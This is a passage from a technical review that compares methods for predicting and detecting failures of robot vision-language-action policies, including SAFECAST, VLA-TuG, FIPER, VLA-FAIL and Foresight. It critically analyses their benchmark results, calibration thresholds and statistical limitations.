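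In simulation, the team added distractor objects and used ChatGPT to write three paraphrases of each instruction. To limit near-duplicates, they also rejected any new training rollout whose gripper path nearly matched that of an existing one for the same task and outcome. On a real Franka arm, they varied the scene with clutter, different backgrounds, and new or rearranged objects, and varied the instructions with paraphrases and negation, sometimes changing both at once.

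These rollouts can be added to the training data or the calibration data. Adding them to the training data changes the score, because the probe then learns from successes and failures in clutter. Adding them to the calibration data changes only the threshold. If successful rollouts in clutter have higher scores, the threshold rises, which prevents false alarms but can also cause the detector to miss failures. SAFECAST does both, and Rajaprakash and colleagues also tested each change separately.

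The simulated test used LIBERO-Plus, an altered version of LIBERO, with 2,406 rollouts per policy. The real test included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions of the arm. The results use the area under the curve of true positive rate against false alarm rate, and F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The area covers only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reach, so it isn't comparable with the AUROC values elsewhere, and values below 0.5 don't mean worse than chance.

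| Policy and setting | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, alarm on every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.594 | 0.801 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| π0, real arm | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.550 | 0.666 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, although the gain in area for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The last column shows that, for π0 on the real arm, raising an alarm on every rollout gives a much higher F1 than either method. F1 favours constant alarms when most rollouts fail, but a gap this large means that both methods miss many failures. The figures also pool all the changes in the test rollouts, so they don't show how much SAFE's performance drops when only the clutter,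 lighting or wording changes.

The benefits of changing the training data and changing the threshold don't always add up. For π0 on the real arm, using contrast sets only in training gave an F1 of 0.584, compared with 0.541 when they were also used in calibration. For OpenVLA in simulation, using them only in calibration reduced F1 by 0.11 at a false-alarm target of 2%, as would be expected if the predictor missed more failures at the higher threshold.

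More variety didn't reliably help either. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, passive-voice instructions and double negatives. Pooling these generally worked less well than using only distractor objects and paraphrases, except on the area measure for π0. They also report that visual and language changes work best together. This holds for F1, but not for π0's average area, which was 0.469 with visual changes alone and 0.282 with both. Choosing a contrast set therefore still takes trial and error, and someone has to guess in advance what will change in deployment. The team also concedes that the method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, because the contrast rollouts only approximate the new conditions.

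One result bears on whether a probe can move from simulation to a real robot, a question SAFE left open. A probe for π0 trained entirely in simulation, with real contrast-set rollouts used only to set its threshold, had an average F1 of 0.523 and an area of 0.410 on the real arm. A probe trained and calibrated on real data alone had 0.478 and 0.228. Both F1 values are low, and the real dataset had only 17 successes and 27 failures in its ordinary training portion, so plentiful simulated data beat very scarce real data.

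### Training for the moment before the failure

Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot both train the score to be low before a failure begins and high afterward. This suits detecting a failure that has already begun, but a score that followed this pattern perfectly would give no warning beforehand.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore label failed rollouts almost the opposite way. For their probe, VLA-TuG, they label every step up to the onset of failure as a failure and leave out every later step. The later steps show what a failed attempt looks like, which doesn't help the probe recognize one that is about to fail, and labelling them normal would be wrong.

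This brings back the conflict that the other two methods were designed to remove. That may be acceptable for prediction, because any warning sign has to be somewhere in those early steps, and the network can find it only if early steps in failed rollouts are labelled differently from those in successful ones. Early detection got worse when the team switched to other labelling schemes on LIBERO-X, a varied extension of LIBERO.

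The probe is an LSTM with 6.6 million parameters. It takes activations from the middle of the policy's network, averaged separately over the two camera images and the instruction, and adds 0.12 milliseconds per call on a GPU. Gemini, a VLM, labelled the onset and type of each failure from the recordings for about one cent per failed rollout, far cheaper than human labelling. Gemini's labels are used for both training and testing, so a systematic error in their timing would affect both.

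Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught early only if the first alarm comes at or before the onset. They average this early true positive rate over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A predictor that raised alarms as often on successes as it did before failures would score 0.20. The tests on unseen tasks used π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, with part of the LIBERO-10 scenes hidden from the camera in half the rollouts:

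| Policy and unseen setting | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 0.349 | 0.399 | 0.479 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 0.512 | 0.392 | 0.474 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new tasks | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.402 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new combinations of skill, object and place | 0.412 | 0.462 | 0.470 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new skills | 0.301 | 0.235 | 0.390 |
| GR00T, real Kinova arm | 0.251 | 0.202 | 0.258 |

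VLA-TuG clearly leads on π0.5 and on entirely new skills, such as pushing a button when no training task involved one. Elsewhere it matches the better SAFE version or falls slightly behind. The headline gain of "up to 30%" is the relative increase from 0.301 to 0.390, a difference of 9 points. On the real arm, all three predictors are close to the 0.20 of an uninformative alarm, so early warning on unfamiliar real tasks barely works yet.

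Podolinsky and colleagues also reimplemented FailureSpot, which has no public code. Their version scored lower than SAFE-LSTM in four of the five simulated settings. A faithful version might do better, but one would expect lower scores from labels that teach a network to wait for the onset of failure.

VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure from a list of ten, which includes grasping the wrong object, missing the grasp, choosing the wrong destination and getting stuck. A robot could then respond differently to a missed grasp and a knocked-over glass. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, the balanced accuracy of its first guess was up to 79% higher than that of a baseline that always names the most common kind. If all ten kinds occur in the test, the baseline's balanced accuracy is 0.10, so even the best result would be only about 0.18. On unseen real tasks, the improvement was 8%. VLA-TuG's top three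 guesses also beat the baseline, but three possible kinds of failure give a robot little information for planning its response.

### A calibration method that can abstain

Conformal prediction limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. VLA-TuG can instead use Learn-then-Test, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues that can enforce limits on both. The user chooses a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum early true positive rate. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, the method tests the hypothesis that the threshold violates at least one of these targets, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration rollouts provide strong evidence against that hypothesis. It then picks the accepted threshold that catches the most failures early. If it accepts none, it returns no threshold.

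With 80 successful calibration rollouts and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold passes the test only if it causes at most 6 false alarms (7.5%), while ordinary conformal prediction would accept 15. The test is this strict because the method tries many thresholds, so each one has to pass a binomial test at a significance level of 0.0025. In return, the Learn-then-Test guarantee holds with 90% probability for the particular calibration set used, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average over many sets.

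Podolinsky and colleagues tested this method on 14 combinations of tasks and random seeds from LIBERO-X, with false-alarm targets from 10 to 50%. At targets of 15% and above, the method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. Whenever it returned one, both limits held on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, where no guarantee applies, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of the runs with a threshold, depending on the target, and the early-detection limit held in 57 to 90%. With a constant conformal threshold, the false-alarm limit held in 57 to 71% of runs on seen tasks and in at most 21% on unseen tasks.

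Learn-then-Test's advantage over conformal prediction is smaller than it looks. A guarantee that holds on average allows many individual runs to exceed the target, so 57 to 71% on seen tasks is consistent with that guarantee. Learn-then-Test also dropped the runs it couldn't certify, which were probably the harder ones, while conformal prediction had to return a threshold for every run. Much of the remaining advantage comes from a more cautious threshold, which misses more failures.

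It also needs a lot of data. The real-arm experiments left only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration. Even with no false alarms among 14, the binomial test couldn't certify a false alarm rate below about 35%. A team with one robot and a week of recordings would mostly get abstentions.

Having limits on both error rates makes it possible to say how likely an alarm is to be right. If the policy fails in a share π of rollouts, the early true positive rate is at least β and the false alarm rate is at most α, then

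P(failure, given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With β = 0.4 and α = 0.2, the bound is 0.75 for a policy that fails 60% of the time and less than 0.10 for one that fails 5% of the time. In the LIBERO-X runs, the bounds ranged from 0.58 to 0.71. GR00T failed in 58% of those rollouts, so the lowest bound guarantees no more than raising an alarm on every rollout would achieve.

### What an alarm is worth

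An alarm helps only if it leads to a useful response. Podolinsky and colleagues show a few examples in which a nudge to the arm after an alarm saved the attempt, but they didn't measure how often this works. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) measures how often a very simple response works. When the predicted failure probability passes a threshold, the controller pauses the policy, moves the arm back along the path it has just taken, and lets the unchanged policy try again.

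The controller replays in reverse the movements that the arm actually made, not the ones the policy commanded, because an obstacle may have blocked some of the commanded ones. On LIBERO, it also reverses the gripper commands, so backing up past a grasp opens the gripper. It can't restore the scene, so an object that the robot has knocked over stays where it fell.

The failure prediction head is a small network that takes as input activations the policy already computes. Like SAFE, it learns from whole-rollout labels, without the refinements described above. Landeg and Tambe tested it in simulation on the four LIBERO suites, with policies including SmolVLA, a compact VLA with 450 million parameters. LIBERO-Long in the table below is another name for LIBERO-10.

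| Policy | Head parameters (share of policy) | Training rollouts (failed) | Success on LIBERO-Long without backtracking | Change on LIBERO-Long | Change over all four suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 3.97 million (0.88%) | 20,000 (3,464) | 61.0% | +7.4 points | +3.4 points |
| π0-FAST | 17.35 million (0.50%) | 7,953 (812) | 85.3% | +7.1 points | +1.7 points |
| π0.5 | 17.35 million (0.48%) | 14,000 (676) | 94.7% | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |

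On LIBERO-Long, backtracking removed between 19% and 48% of the failures. Runs with and without backtracking both had twice the usual step limit, and backward moves counted toward it, so extra time doesn't explain the gain. Landeg and Tambe tuned the controller on LIBERO-Long using three of the five random seeds. On the other two seeds, the gains were 7.2 points for SmolVLA and 7.4 for π0-FAST, but only 0.7 for π0.5.

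This is better evidence of practical value than any accuracy figure, but it comes from favourable conditions. The team trained and tested the head on rollouts from the same four suites, so the result does not show how well it works on unseen tasks. Training also took thousands of rollouts per policy. The better the policy, the more rollouts it takes to collect each failure, and π0.5 produced only 676 failures in 14,000 attempts. Running that many attempts is easy in a simulator but hardly possible on a real arm.

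False alarms can also do more harm when a policy is good, because there are more successes to spoil. Let F and S be the shares of rollouts that would fail and succeed without backtracking. If backtracking rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by cF − bS. On the LIBERO-Object suite, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would lower the success rate even if backtracking rescued every failure. SmolVLA, which succeeds on 94.7% of attempts there, did 0.2 points worse with backtracking than without it.

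## FIPER: predicting failure without examples of failure

FIPER and two related methods avoid the cost of collecting failures by learning only from successes.

Avoiding the need for failure data doesn't always save much work. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot gathered its own failure data in about 2,000 attempts over roughly two hours. But that robot reset the scene by itself after each attempt, which is much harder to do with a spilled drink than with a block.

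The drawback is that unfamiliar situations can trigger false alarms. In one of the team's tasks, a robot wipes up a spill with a towel. The demonstrations contained only white and gray towels, but the robot sometimes succeeded with a green one. An alarm triggered by the green towel would be false in those cases.

### FAIL-Detect: one score and a moving threshold

FAIL-Detect, developed by Xu and colleagues, has two stages. The first reduces the policy's latest observations, its planned actions or both to a single number, called a score. The second compares this score with a functional conformal band. The stages are independent, so the team could try nine different scores, most of them with the same kind of threshold.

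Their own score, logpZO, uses a flow model, a network that learns a reversible path between random noise and real data. The team trained it on observations from successful demonstrations. In use, it runs backward, turning each new observation into a noise vector. A familiar observation gives a vector that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to give a longer vector. The score is the vector's squared length. For a vector of 100 numbers, ordinary noise has a squared length of about 100, so a score of 300 would be a clear warning.

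The tests covered four simulated tasks and two towel tasks on a two-armed robot. The unfamiliar condition in simulation was a camera raised by 10 cm partway through a rollout. On the real robot, it was either a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it or a towel of a different colour. The best balanced accuracy in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. No single detector reached these averages, because the best one varied by setting, and a user would have to choose one in advance. logpZO was the most consistent, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the robot.

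The logpZO score was also much faster to compute than STAC, the action-consistency score from a monitor called Sentinel. STAC draws many action chunks at every call and measures how much successive sets disagree where they overlap. With 256 chunks per call, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, while logpZO took 0.04 seconds or less.

Unfamiliar conditions hurt failure prediction more on the real robot than in simulation. Thresholds from normal rollouts still worked after the simulated camera moved, but most scores did worse with them when the real towel was crumpled or green, and some flagged nearly every success. Calibrating on successes from the changed setting helped, but required running the policy there first. Xu and colleagues note that the flagged successes were often slow and jerky, and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable where the quality of the movement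 matters, but they are still false alarms for someone who only wants the towel folded.

### FIPER's observation score

Römer and colleagues designed FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime) to reduce such false alarms. It predicts failure only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain at the same time.

The observation score comes from random network distillation (RND), which uses two neural networks. The target network, g, has random weights that never change. The predictor network, f, learns to reproduce the target's output on observations from successful rollouts. The score for an observation O is the distance between the two outputs:

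s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖.

The target's output is an arbitrary pattern that f can learn only where it has data. The two outputs therefore nearly agree on familiar observations and usually differ more on unfamiliar ones.

Both networks take the observation embedding as input. The policy's encoder produces this vector by compressing the observations it receives. The encoder was trained together with the policy, so it should already discard much of the visual detail that doesn't affect the task. RND on raw images worked significantly worse. Reusing the encoder also makes it possible to train f on very few rollouts.

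### FIPER's action score

Disagreement among several action chunks sampled for the same images can indicate uncertainty, but it can also be harmless. If half the demonstrations went around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy may plan either route, so the variance of its plans is large even though both routes work.

FIPER therefore uses entropy, which measures how many different places the plans lead to, regardless of how far apart these are. It draws between 30 and 256 chunks per call, depending on the task. For each future step i, it divides the space around the planned gripper positions into cells and computes the share p_c of plans that fall into each cell c. The entropy at that step is

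E_i = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c,

and the action-chunk entropy (ACE) is the sum of E_i over all the steps in the chunk.

If 16 of 32 plans fall into one cell on the left and 16 into one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 plans spread evenly over 16 neighbouring cells, the entropy is 4 bits, even though the variance may be smaller. STAC has difficulty with the first case. When the plans are split before the robot commits to a side and all go left one call later, STAC measures a large disagreement, while ACE falls from 1 bit to 0.

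### Windows and the "both" rule

A policy can often recover from one odd image, so FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent calls to the policy. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step's scores, they got false alarms on most successful rollouts. Summing the scores from the start of the rollout gave late alarms and worked much better on tasks where failures last far longer than successes. They conclude that this running total mostly detects failures by their length.

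FIPER's windows of 25 and 50 calls are long, however. The longest rollout in the chair-pushing task had 22 calls, so both scores were running totals in that task. The thresholds in the main results vary over time, which should limit the effect of length because FIPER compares each total with totals from successful rollouts at the same step.

FIPER sets a separate threshold for each score and raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same step. This can't produce more false alarms than either score alone, so a conformal limit on one score's false alarm rate also holds for the pair. However, the main results use thresholds set separately for each step, which don't have this guarantee.

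### Five environments

Three of the five test environments are simulated. An arm pushes two blocks into boxes of the same colour (Sorting), an arm places a block on a target area (Stacking), and a T-shaped object has to slide into position (PushT). On real hardware, an arm folds a rope into a pretzel, and a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful rollouts to train and calibrate the predictors in each simulated environment and 10 in each real one. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the number of test rollouts in brackets:

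| Environment | logpZO | STAC | Observation score alone | ACE alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (400) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking (800) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT (300) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel, real (20) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair, real (20) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average accuracy | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
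| Average detection time | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

FIPER has the best average, but almost all of its advantage over ACE alone comes from the chair task. In simulation, the two are within a point of each other. On the chair task, adding the observation score reduced the false alarm rate from 40% to 7%. The test had only about a dozen successful rollouts, so this is a difference of roughly four false alarms.

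The pretzel result is similarly uncertain. FIPER caught all ten failures, including the two from twisting the rope. A predictor that catches 74% of failures would catch all ten about one time in 20.

FIPER's earlier alarms depend on its threshold. Römer and colleagues gave each method the window and threshold type that worked best for it across all the environments. FIPER used the sensitive threshold at each step, while logpZO and STAC used a constant one. With a constant threshold, FIPER's detection time is 0.45, later than that of logpZO or STAC, though its accuracy of 0.73 is still higher than theirs.

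This selection also weakens the claim that FIPER needs no examples of failure. FIPER was trained and calibrated on successful rollouts, but its settings were chosen by timestep-wise accuracy, which requires failed rollouts to compute. A team with no recorded failures would have to guess the settings or copy them from another task.

The experiments also tested whether FIPER's scores respond to failure or merely to novelty. In simulation, they compared successes under altered conditions with failures under normal ones. A pure novelty detector would score the successes higher, but both of FIPER's scores were higher on average for the failures. However, the scores of successes and failures can still overlap a lot when their averages differ. PCA-kmeans, a baseline that measures the distance to clusters of familiar observations, also scored failures higher on average, yet it flagged 76% of successes.

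### "Both" against "either"

To test the rule itself, Römer and colleagues compared it with a version that raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold:

| Threshold | Failures caught, both | Failures caught, either | False alarms, both | False alarms, either | Balanced accuracy, both | Balanced accuracy, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
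| Functional band | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Separate limit at each step | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The reported 91% of failures predicted under "both" comes from the last row. Römer and colleagues take it as evidence that most failures combine unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the limits in that row are so sensitive that at least one score crosses its limit in 95% of successful rollouts. With the functional band, both scores crossed their limits in 72% of failures.

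Comparing the rules within a row also puts "either" at a disadvantage, because it needs higher thresholds to keep false alarms down. A fairer comparison uses two cells with similar catch rates. "Either" with a constant threshold caught 93% of failures with false alarms on 57% of successes, while "both" with the separate limits caught 91% with false alarms on 35%. "Both" was still more accurate, though its alarms came later, 30% of the way through the rollout instead of 20%. Römer and colleagues suggest "either" for settings where a missed failure could hurt someone, but at these false alarm rates the robot would stop during most of its successful attempts.

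### VLA-FAIL: similar signals at a lower cost

FIPER's experiments cover only policies trained for a single task, and drawing dozens of chunks per call takes a lot of computation with a large VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also combines measures of unfamiliarity and action uncertainty, but computing them requires little beyond the policy's normal operation.

The first measure uses activations from the VLA's last layer, as SAFE does, but without failure labels. Because π0.5, like π0, starts each chunk from random noise, its activations differ from call to call even when the images don't. VLA-FAIL removes this variation by computing the activations from the same noise every time. RND applied to π0.5's activations scored 0.73 on the paper's main accuracy measure with fixed noise, but only 0.49 with ordinary random noise.

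For the activation vector at each position in the action chunk, the team computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the data used to fine-tune the policy. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new vector f is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

For a single number, d² is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a value of 3.5 gives 3² = 9. The covariance matrix extends this to many numbers that vary together. The failure score is the largest d² over all the positions in the chunk. RND and logpZO did about as well as this score on average when applied to the same activations, but took more than twice as long to prepare.

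The second measure, action chunk consistency, compares the unexecuted end of the previous chunk with the start of the new one. It divides the average difference between the planned gripper positions by the range of the planned movement, so a mismatch of 1 cm counts as 0.5 in a 2 cm movement and as 0.05 in a 20 cm movement. Successful policies also change their plans occasionally, so the score is a moving average in which each new value has a weight of one tenth. The measure needs one chunk per call, whereas STAC needs many.

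VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either measure crosses its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both to do so. Seligmann and colleagues chose this rule because the two measures seemed to catch different failures. Consistency works well when the robot moves jerkily, while the activation distance works better when the robot keeps retrying the same movement or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene.

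They tested π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, on six real-robot tasks with about 80 rollouts each, and on LIBERO-Plus. Their main accuracy measure is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against true positive rate. A perfect detector scores 1 and an uninformative one scores the failure rate, so the values below can be compared only within a row. The real-robot rows are averages over the six tasks.

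| Policy and setting | ACE, 32 chunks | STAC, 32 chunks | Consistency alone | Activation distance alone | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, real | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, real | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

VLA-FAIL is competitive with the methods that draw 32 chunks, and its results vary far less than STAC's. The consistency score alone does at least as well as the combination in every row, so these averages don't support the claim by Seligmann and colleagues that only the combination is reliable across tasks. Adding the activation distance speeds up detection, but only for X-VLA. A companion measure averages detection time over levels of precision and counts missed failures as 1. Adding the activation distance lowered it from 0.27 to 0.18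 for X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, while the values for π0.5 were 0.46 and 0.47. The comparison includes only the action half of FIPER, so it doesn't show which complete method is better.

The advantage in speed is much clearer. VLA-FAIL lengthened each call from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π0.5. The methods that use 32 chunks were too slow to run live, so the team had to evaluate them on recordings. But VLA-FAIL first needs a pass over the fine-tuning data, which took about an hour for one task and is impossible if the developer hasn't released the data.

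The detector's accuracy also depends on thresholds set from very few rollouts. On the real robot, Seligmann and colleagues calibrated with 20 successful rollouts and a 5% false-alarm target. With those settings, the conformal rule puts each threshold at the highest score reached in any of the 20 rollouts, so one clumsy success can make the detector much less sensitive. In the task that depends on the wording of the instruction, VLA-FAIL caught 92% of X-VLA's failures but only 33% of π0.5's.

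### The policy that is confidently wrong

Suppose a robot arm is told to put the red cup on a shelf but smoothly puts the blue cup there instead. Both cups appeared in training. The images look normal, the activations stay in their usual range, and successive plans agree. FAIL-Detect, FIPER and VLA-FAIL would all probably miss this failure, because none of them compares the result with the instruction. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because the scores look like those of a success. Seligmann and colleagues name two failures of this type, a policy that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction, and suggest adding a VLM to catch them.

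Because FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, it can miss two further kinds of failure. If the policy is uncertain in a familiar scene, the low observation score blocks the alarm. If the policy is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene, the low action score blocks it. Raising an alarm when either score is high can catch both kinds, but causes more false alarms.

In the blue cup example, a probe trained on recorded failures with the wrong cup might find a difference in the activations that distance from normal doesn't reveal, provided that the policy represents the instruction at all. The same probe could miss a failure unlike any in its training data, such as a cup that sticks to the gripper. A method trained on successes might flag that failure simply because it is unusual. Seligmann and colleagues did not include SAFE in their comparison, so their results don't show how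 much accuracy a VLA's failure detector loses by training without failures.

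## Foresight: predicting failure from a world model

A probe like SAFE works only with the policy whose activations it was trained on. A failure predictor built on a world model could monitor several policies, because a world model needs only camera images and planned actions, which every policy has. It could also assess actions before the robot takes them. In *ContactGuard* (2026), for example, a world model predicts the outcome of one proposed action chunk just before the robot makes contact, and the monitor uses that prediction to estimate how likely the chunk is to fail.

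### Sirius-Fleet: two predictors on one world model

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, which lets robots work alone until a monitor predicts trouble and calls a person. Its world model learned from recordings of many tasks. An encoder turns each image into an embedding, and a transformer predicts the next embeddings from the most recent ones. The transformer doesn't receive the planned actions, so it predicts how such a scene usually continues. The team then froze the world model and built two predictors on its embeddings.

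A failure classifier detects known kinds of failure. It learns from earlier rounds of deployment in which people took over when something looked wrong, with the moments before each takeover labelled as failures. A second, distance-based predictor detects unfamiliar states by clustering embeddings from past rollouts of the same task and raising an alarm when a new embedding is too far from the nearest cluster centre. Both predictors average over several predicted futures, so they can raise an alarm before the problem occurs.

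The classifier can miss a problem that nobody has corrected before, and the distance measure can miss a failure that looks familiar. In one recording, a person intervened when the gripper was badly aimed, when the robot paused at the grasp, and when the arm didn't bend down. The classifier flagged all three moments, but the distance measure missed the pause, presumably because a stalled gripper looks much like one that is about to close.

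On five simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues measured how well the alarms overlapped with a person's interventions. The overlap averaged 47% for the distance measure, 59% for the classifier and 74% for both together. If the overlap counts only the interventions that the alarms matched, adding a second source of alarms can't lower it, so it isn't a good measure of unnecessary alarms. Each predictor raised one unnecessary alarm in the recording above.

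In the last round, robots and people together completed about 96% of attempts, both in simulation and on real arms. Without help, the robots completed 40% in simulation and 72% on real arms. The 96% therefore measures the performance of the whole system, including the people, not the monitor's accuracy.

### How Foresight computes its score

*Foresight* adds the planned actions to the world model's input because the same image can mean different things at different points in a task. An object on the table is normal before a grasp, is a sign of a missed grasp after the arm has lifted, and is where it should be after a placement.

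The system builds on V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta. Its visual encoder learned from over a million hours of video to predict hidden parts of a clip as compressed representations instead of pixels. Each time the policy plans a new action chunk, Foresight computes a score in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the last eight camera frames into vectors, 256 per frame, each covering one patch of the image.
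2. A prediction network with 305 million parameters takes these vectors and the planned action chunk, and outputs vectors for what should come next.
3. Averaging over the 256 patches leaves one vector of 1,408 numbers.
4. A causal transformer, a network that can use earlier steps but not later ones, reads all the averaged vectors so far and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.

Foresight kept Meta's encoder fixed but trained the prediction network from scratch on rollouts from each benchmark. The prediction network needs no success or failure labels, because its training target is the encoder's output for the frames that actually followed. The causal transformer does need labels and, like SAFE, learns from one per rollout, with extra weight on early detection. Both networks therefore need to be trained again for a new robot.

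Foresight never explicitly compares its predictions with what happened, but the transformer can pick up a mismatch indirectly because each prediction starts from fresh images. If the model predicted that the arm would lift a cup and the cup is still on the table, the next prediction starts from images of an empty gripper.

A functional conformal band turns the score into an alarm. The team tried 15 false-alarm targets for each method and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, which probably inflates every method's results somewhat. For Foresight, the chosen target was 2% on two of the three simulated benchmarks. A conformal threshold at 2% needs at least 49 successful calibration rollouts, but the data splits leave about 25 on one of these benchmarks and 10 on the other, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't apply there. The prediction network had also trained on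 the calibration rollouts, so they aren't strictly comparable with new ones.

### Results by benchmark and policy

The simulated tests cover LIBERO-Long, ManiSkill-Long (four tasks with at least eight subgoals each) and BEHAVIOR-1K, in which a mobile robot does household chores such as setting mousetraps and cooking hot dogs. Successful rollouts average 253 steps in LIBERO-Long, 1,484 in ManiSkill-Long and 8,557 in BEHAVIOR-1K. The real-world tests use three policies on a small ReactorX arm and one on a Franka arm.

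These are the AUROC values. "Task alone" is the AUROC of a predictor that only recognises the task and outputs that task's failure rate as its score. It is calculated from the published success rates.

| Policy and setting | Rollouts | Task alone | Best baseline | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 500 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| π0-FAST, ManiSkill-Long | 319 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
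| π0.5, BEHAVIOR-1K | 400 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| ACT, real ReactorX | 120 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| π0.5, real ReactorX | 120 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| SmolVLA, real ReactorX | 120 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GR00T N1.5, real Franka | 44 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The LIBERO-Long result is much less impressive than it looks. π0-FAST succeeded on 2% of attempts at one task and 100% at another, so a predictor that only recognised the task would already reach 0.86. Rollout length may also raise the result. *SAFE* compared rollouts at a common length, but *Foresight* takes the highest score over the whole rollout and gives the transformer each step's position, so the transformer can learn that late steps usually belong to failures.

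BEHAVIOR-1K is a better test, because the team collected 50 successes and 50 failures for each task. Balanced accuracy there was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for SAFE-LSTM, the best baseline, matching the advertised gain of 0.14. But AUROC rose by only 0.04, so much of the gain depends on the threshold. The lead in balanced accuracy was smaller on the other two benchmarks, LIBERO-Long (0.94 vs. 0.88) and ManiSkill-Long (0.80 vs. 0.77).

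Part of the lead also comes from the transformer. An LSTM on the same world-model vectors, which allows a closer comparison with SAFE-LSTM, had a higher AUROC than SAFE-LSTM on BEHAVIOR-1K (0.75 to 0.72) but a lower one on LIBERO-Long (0.86 to 0.91) and ManiSkill-Long (0.76 to 0.82). World-model features thus seem to help most on very long tasks, and the policy's own activations may be just as good or better on shorter ones. The baselines are also in some doubt, because SAFE-MLP scored 0.52 on LIBERO-Long here, while *SAFE* reported 0.90 on seen tasks for the same policy and benchmark.

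The most convincing real-robot result is for π0.5 on the ReactorX, where Foresight beat the best baseline by nine points. Task identity is almost no help in predicting failure there, and rollout length is little help because nearly all rollouts ran close to the time limit. However, only about 23 of the 120 rollouts succeeded, leaving about eight successes in each test fold.

A separate system with stricter controls gives better evidence that world models contain failure information. *FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a readout with 33,985 parameters on a different pretrained world model, VLA-JEPA, which was kept entirely frozen. It cut the rollouts of each task to a common length and computed AUROC within each task before averaging, so the readout couldn't raise its score by recognising the task. The average AUROC on held-out rollouts of seven LIBERO tasks was 0.85.

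Pei and colleagues also tested how much the prediction contributes. A readout from the vectors that enter the prediction network scored an AUROC of 0.83, pooled over tasks, and one from the network's final layer scored 0.86. Most of the signal was therefore present before the network predicted anything.

Foresight predicts only a short way ahead. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the policy plans 30 steps at a time in rollouts that last thousands of steps. *Foresight* doesn't report detection times. In its LIBERO example, the robot drops a book partway through, and the alarm comes before the rollout ends. Such an alarm is useful, but it doesn't establish that Foresight can warn of a failure before it starts.

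### Policies absent from the training data

Foresight doesn't need access to a policy's internals, so the team could train it on one policy's rollouts and test it on another's. The last column gives the AUROC from the main tests, in which the team trained Foresight on rollouts from the same policy they tested it on.

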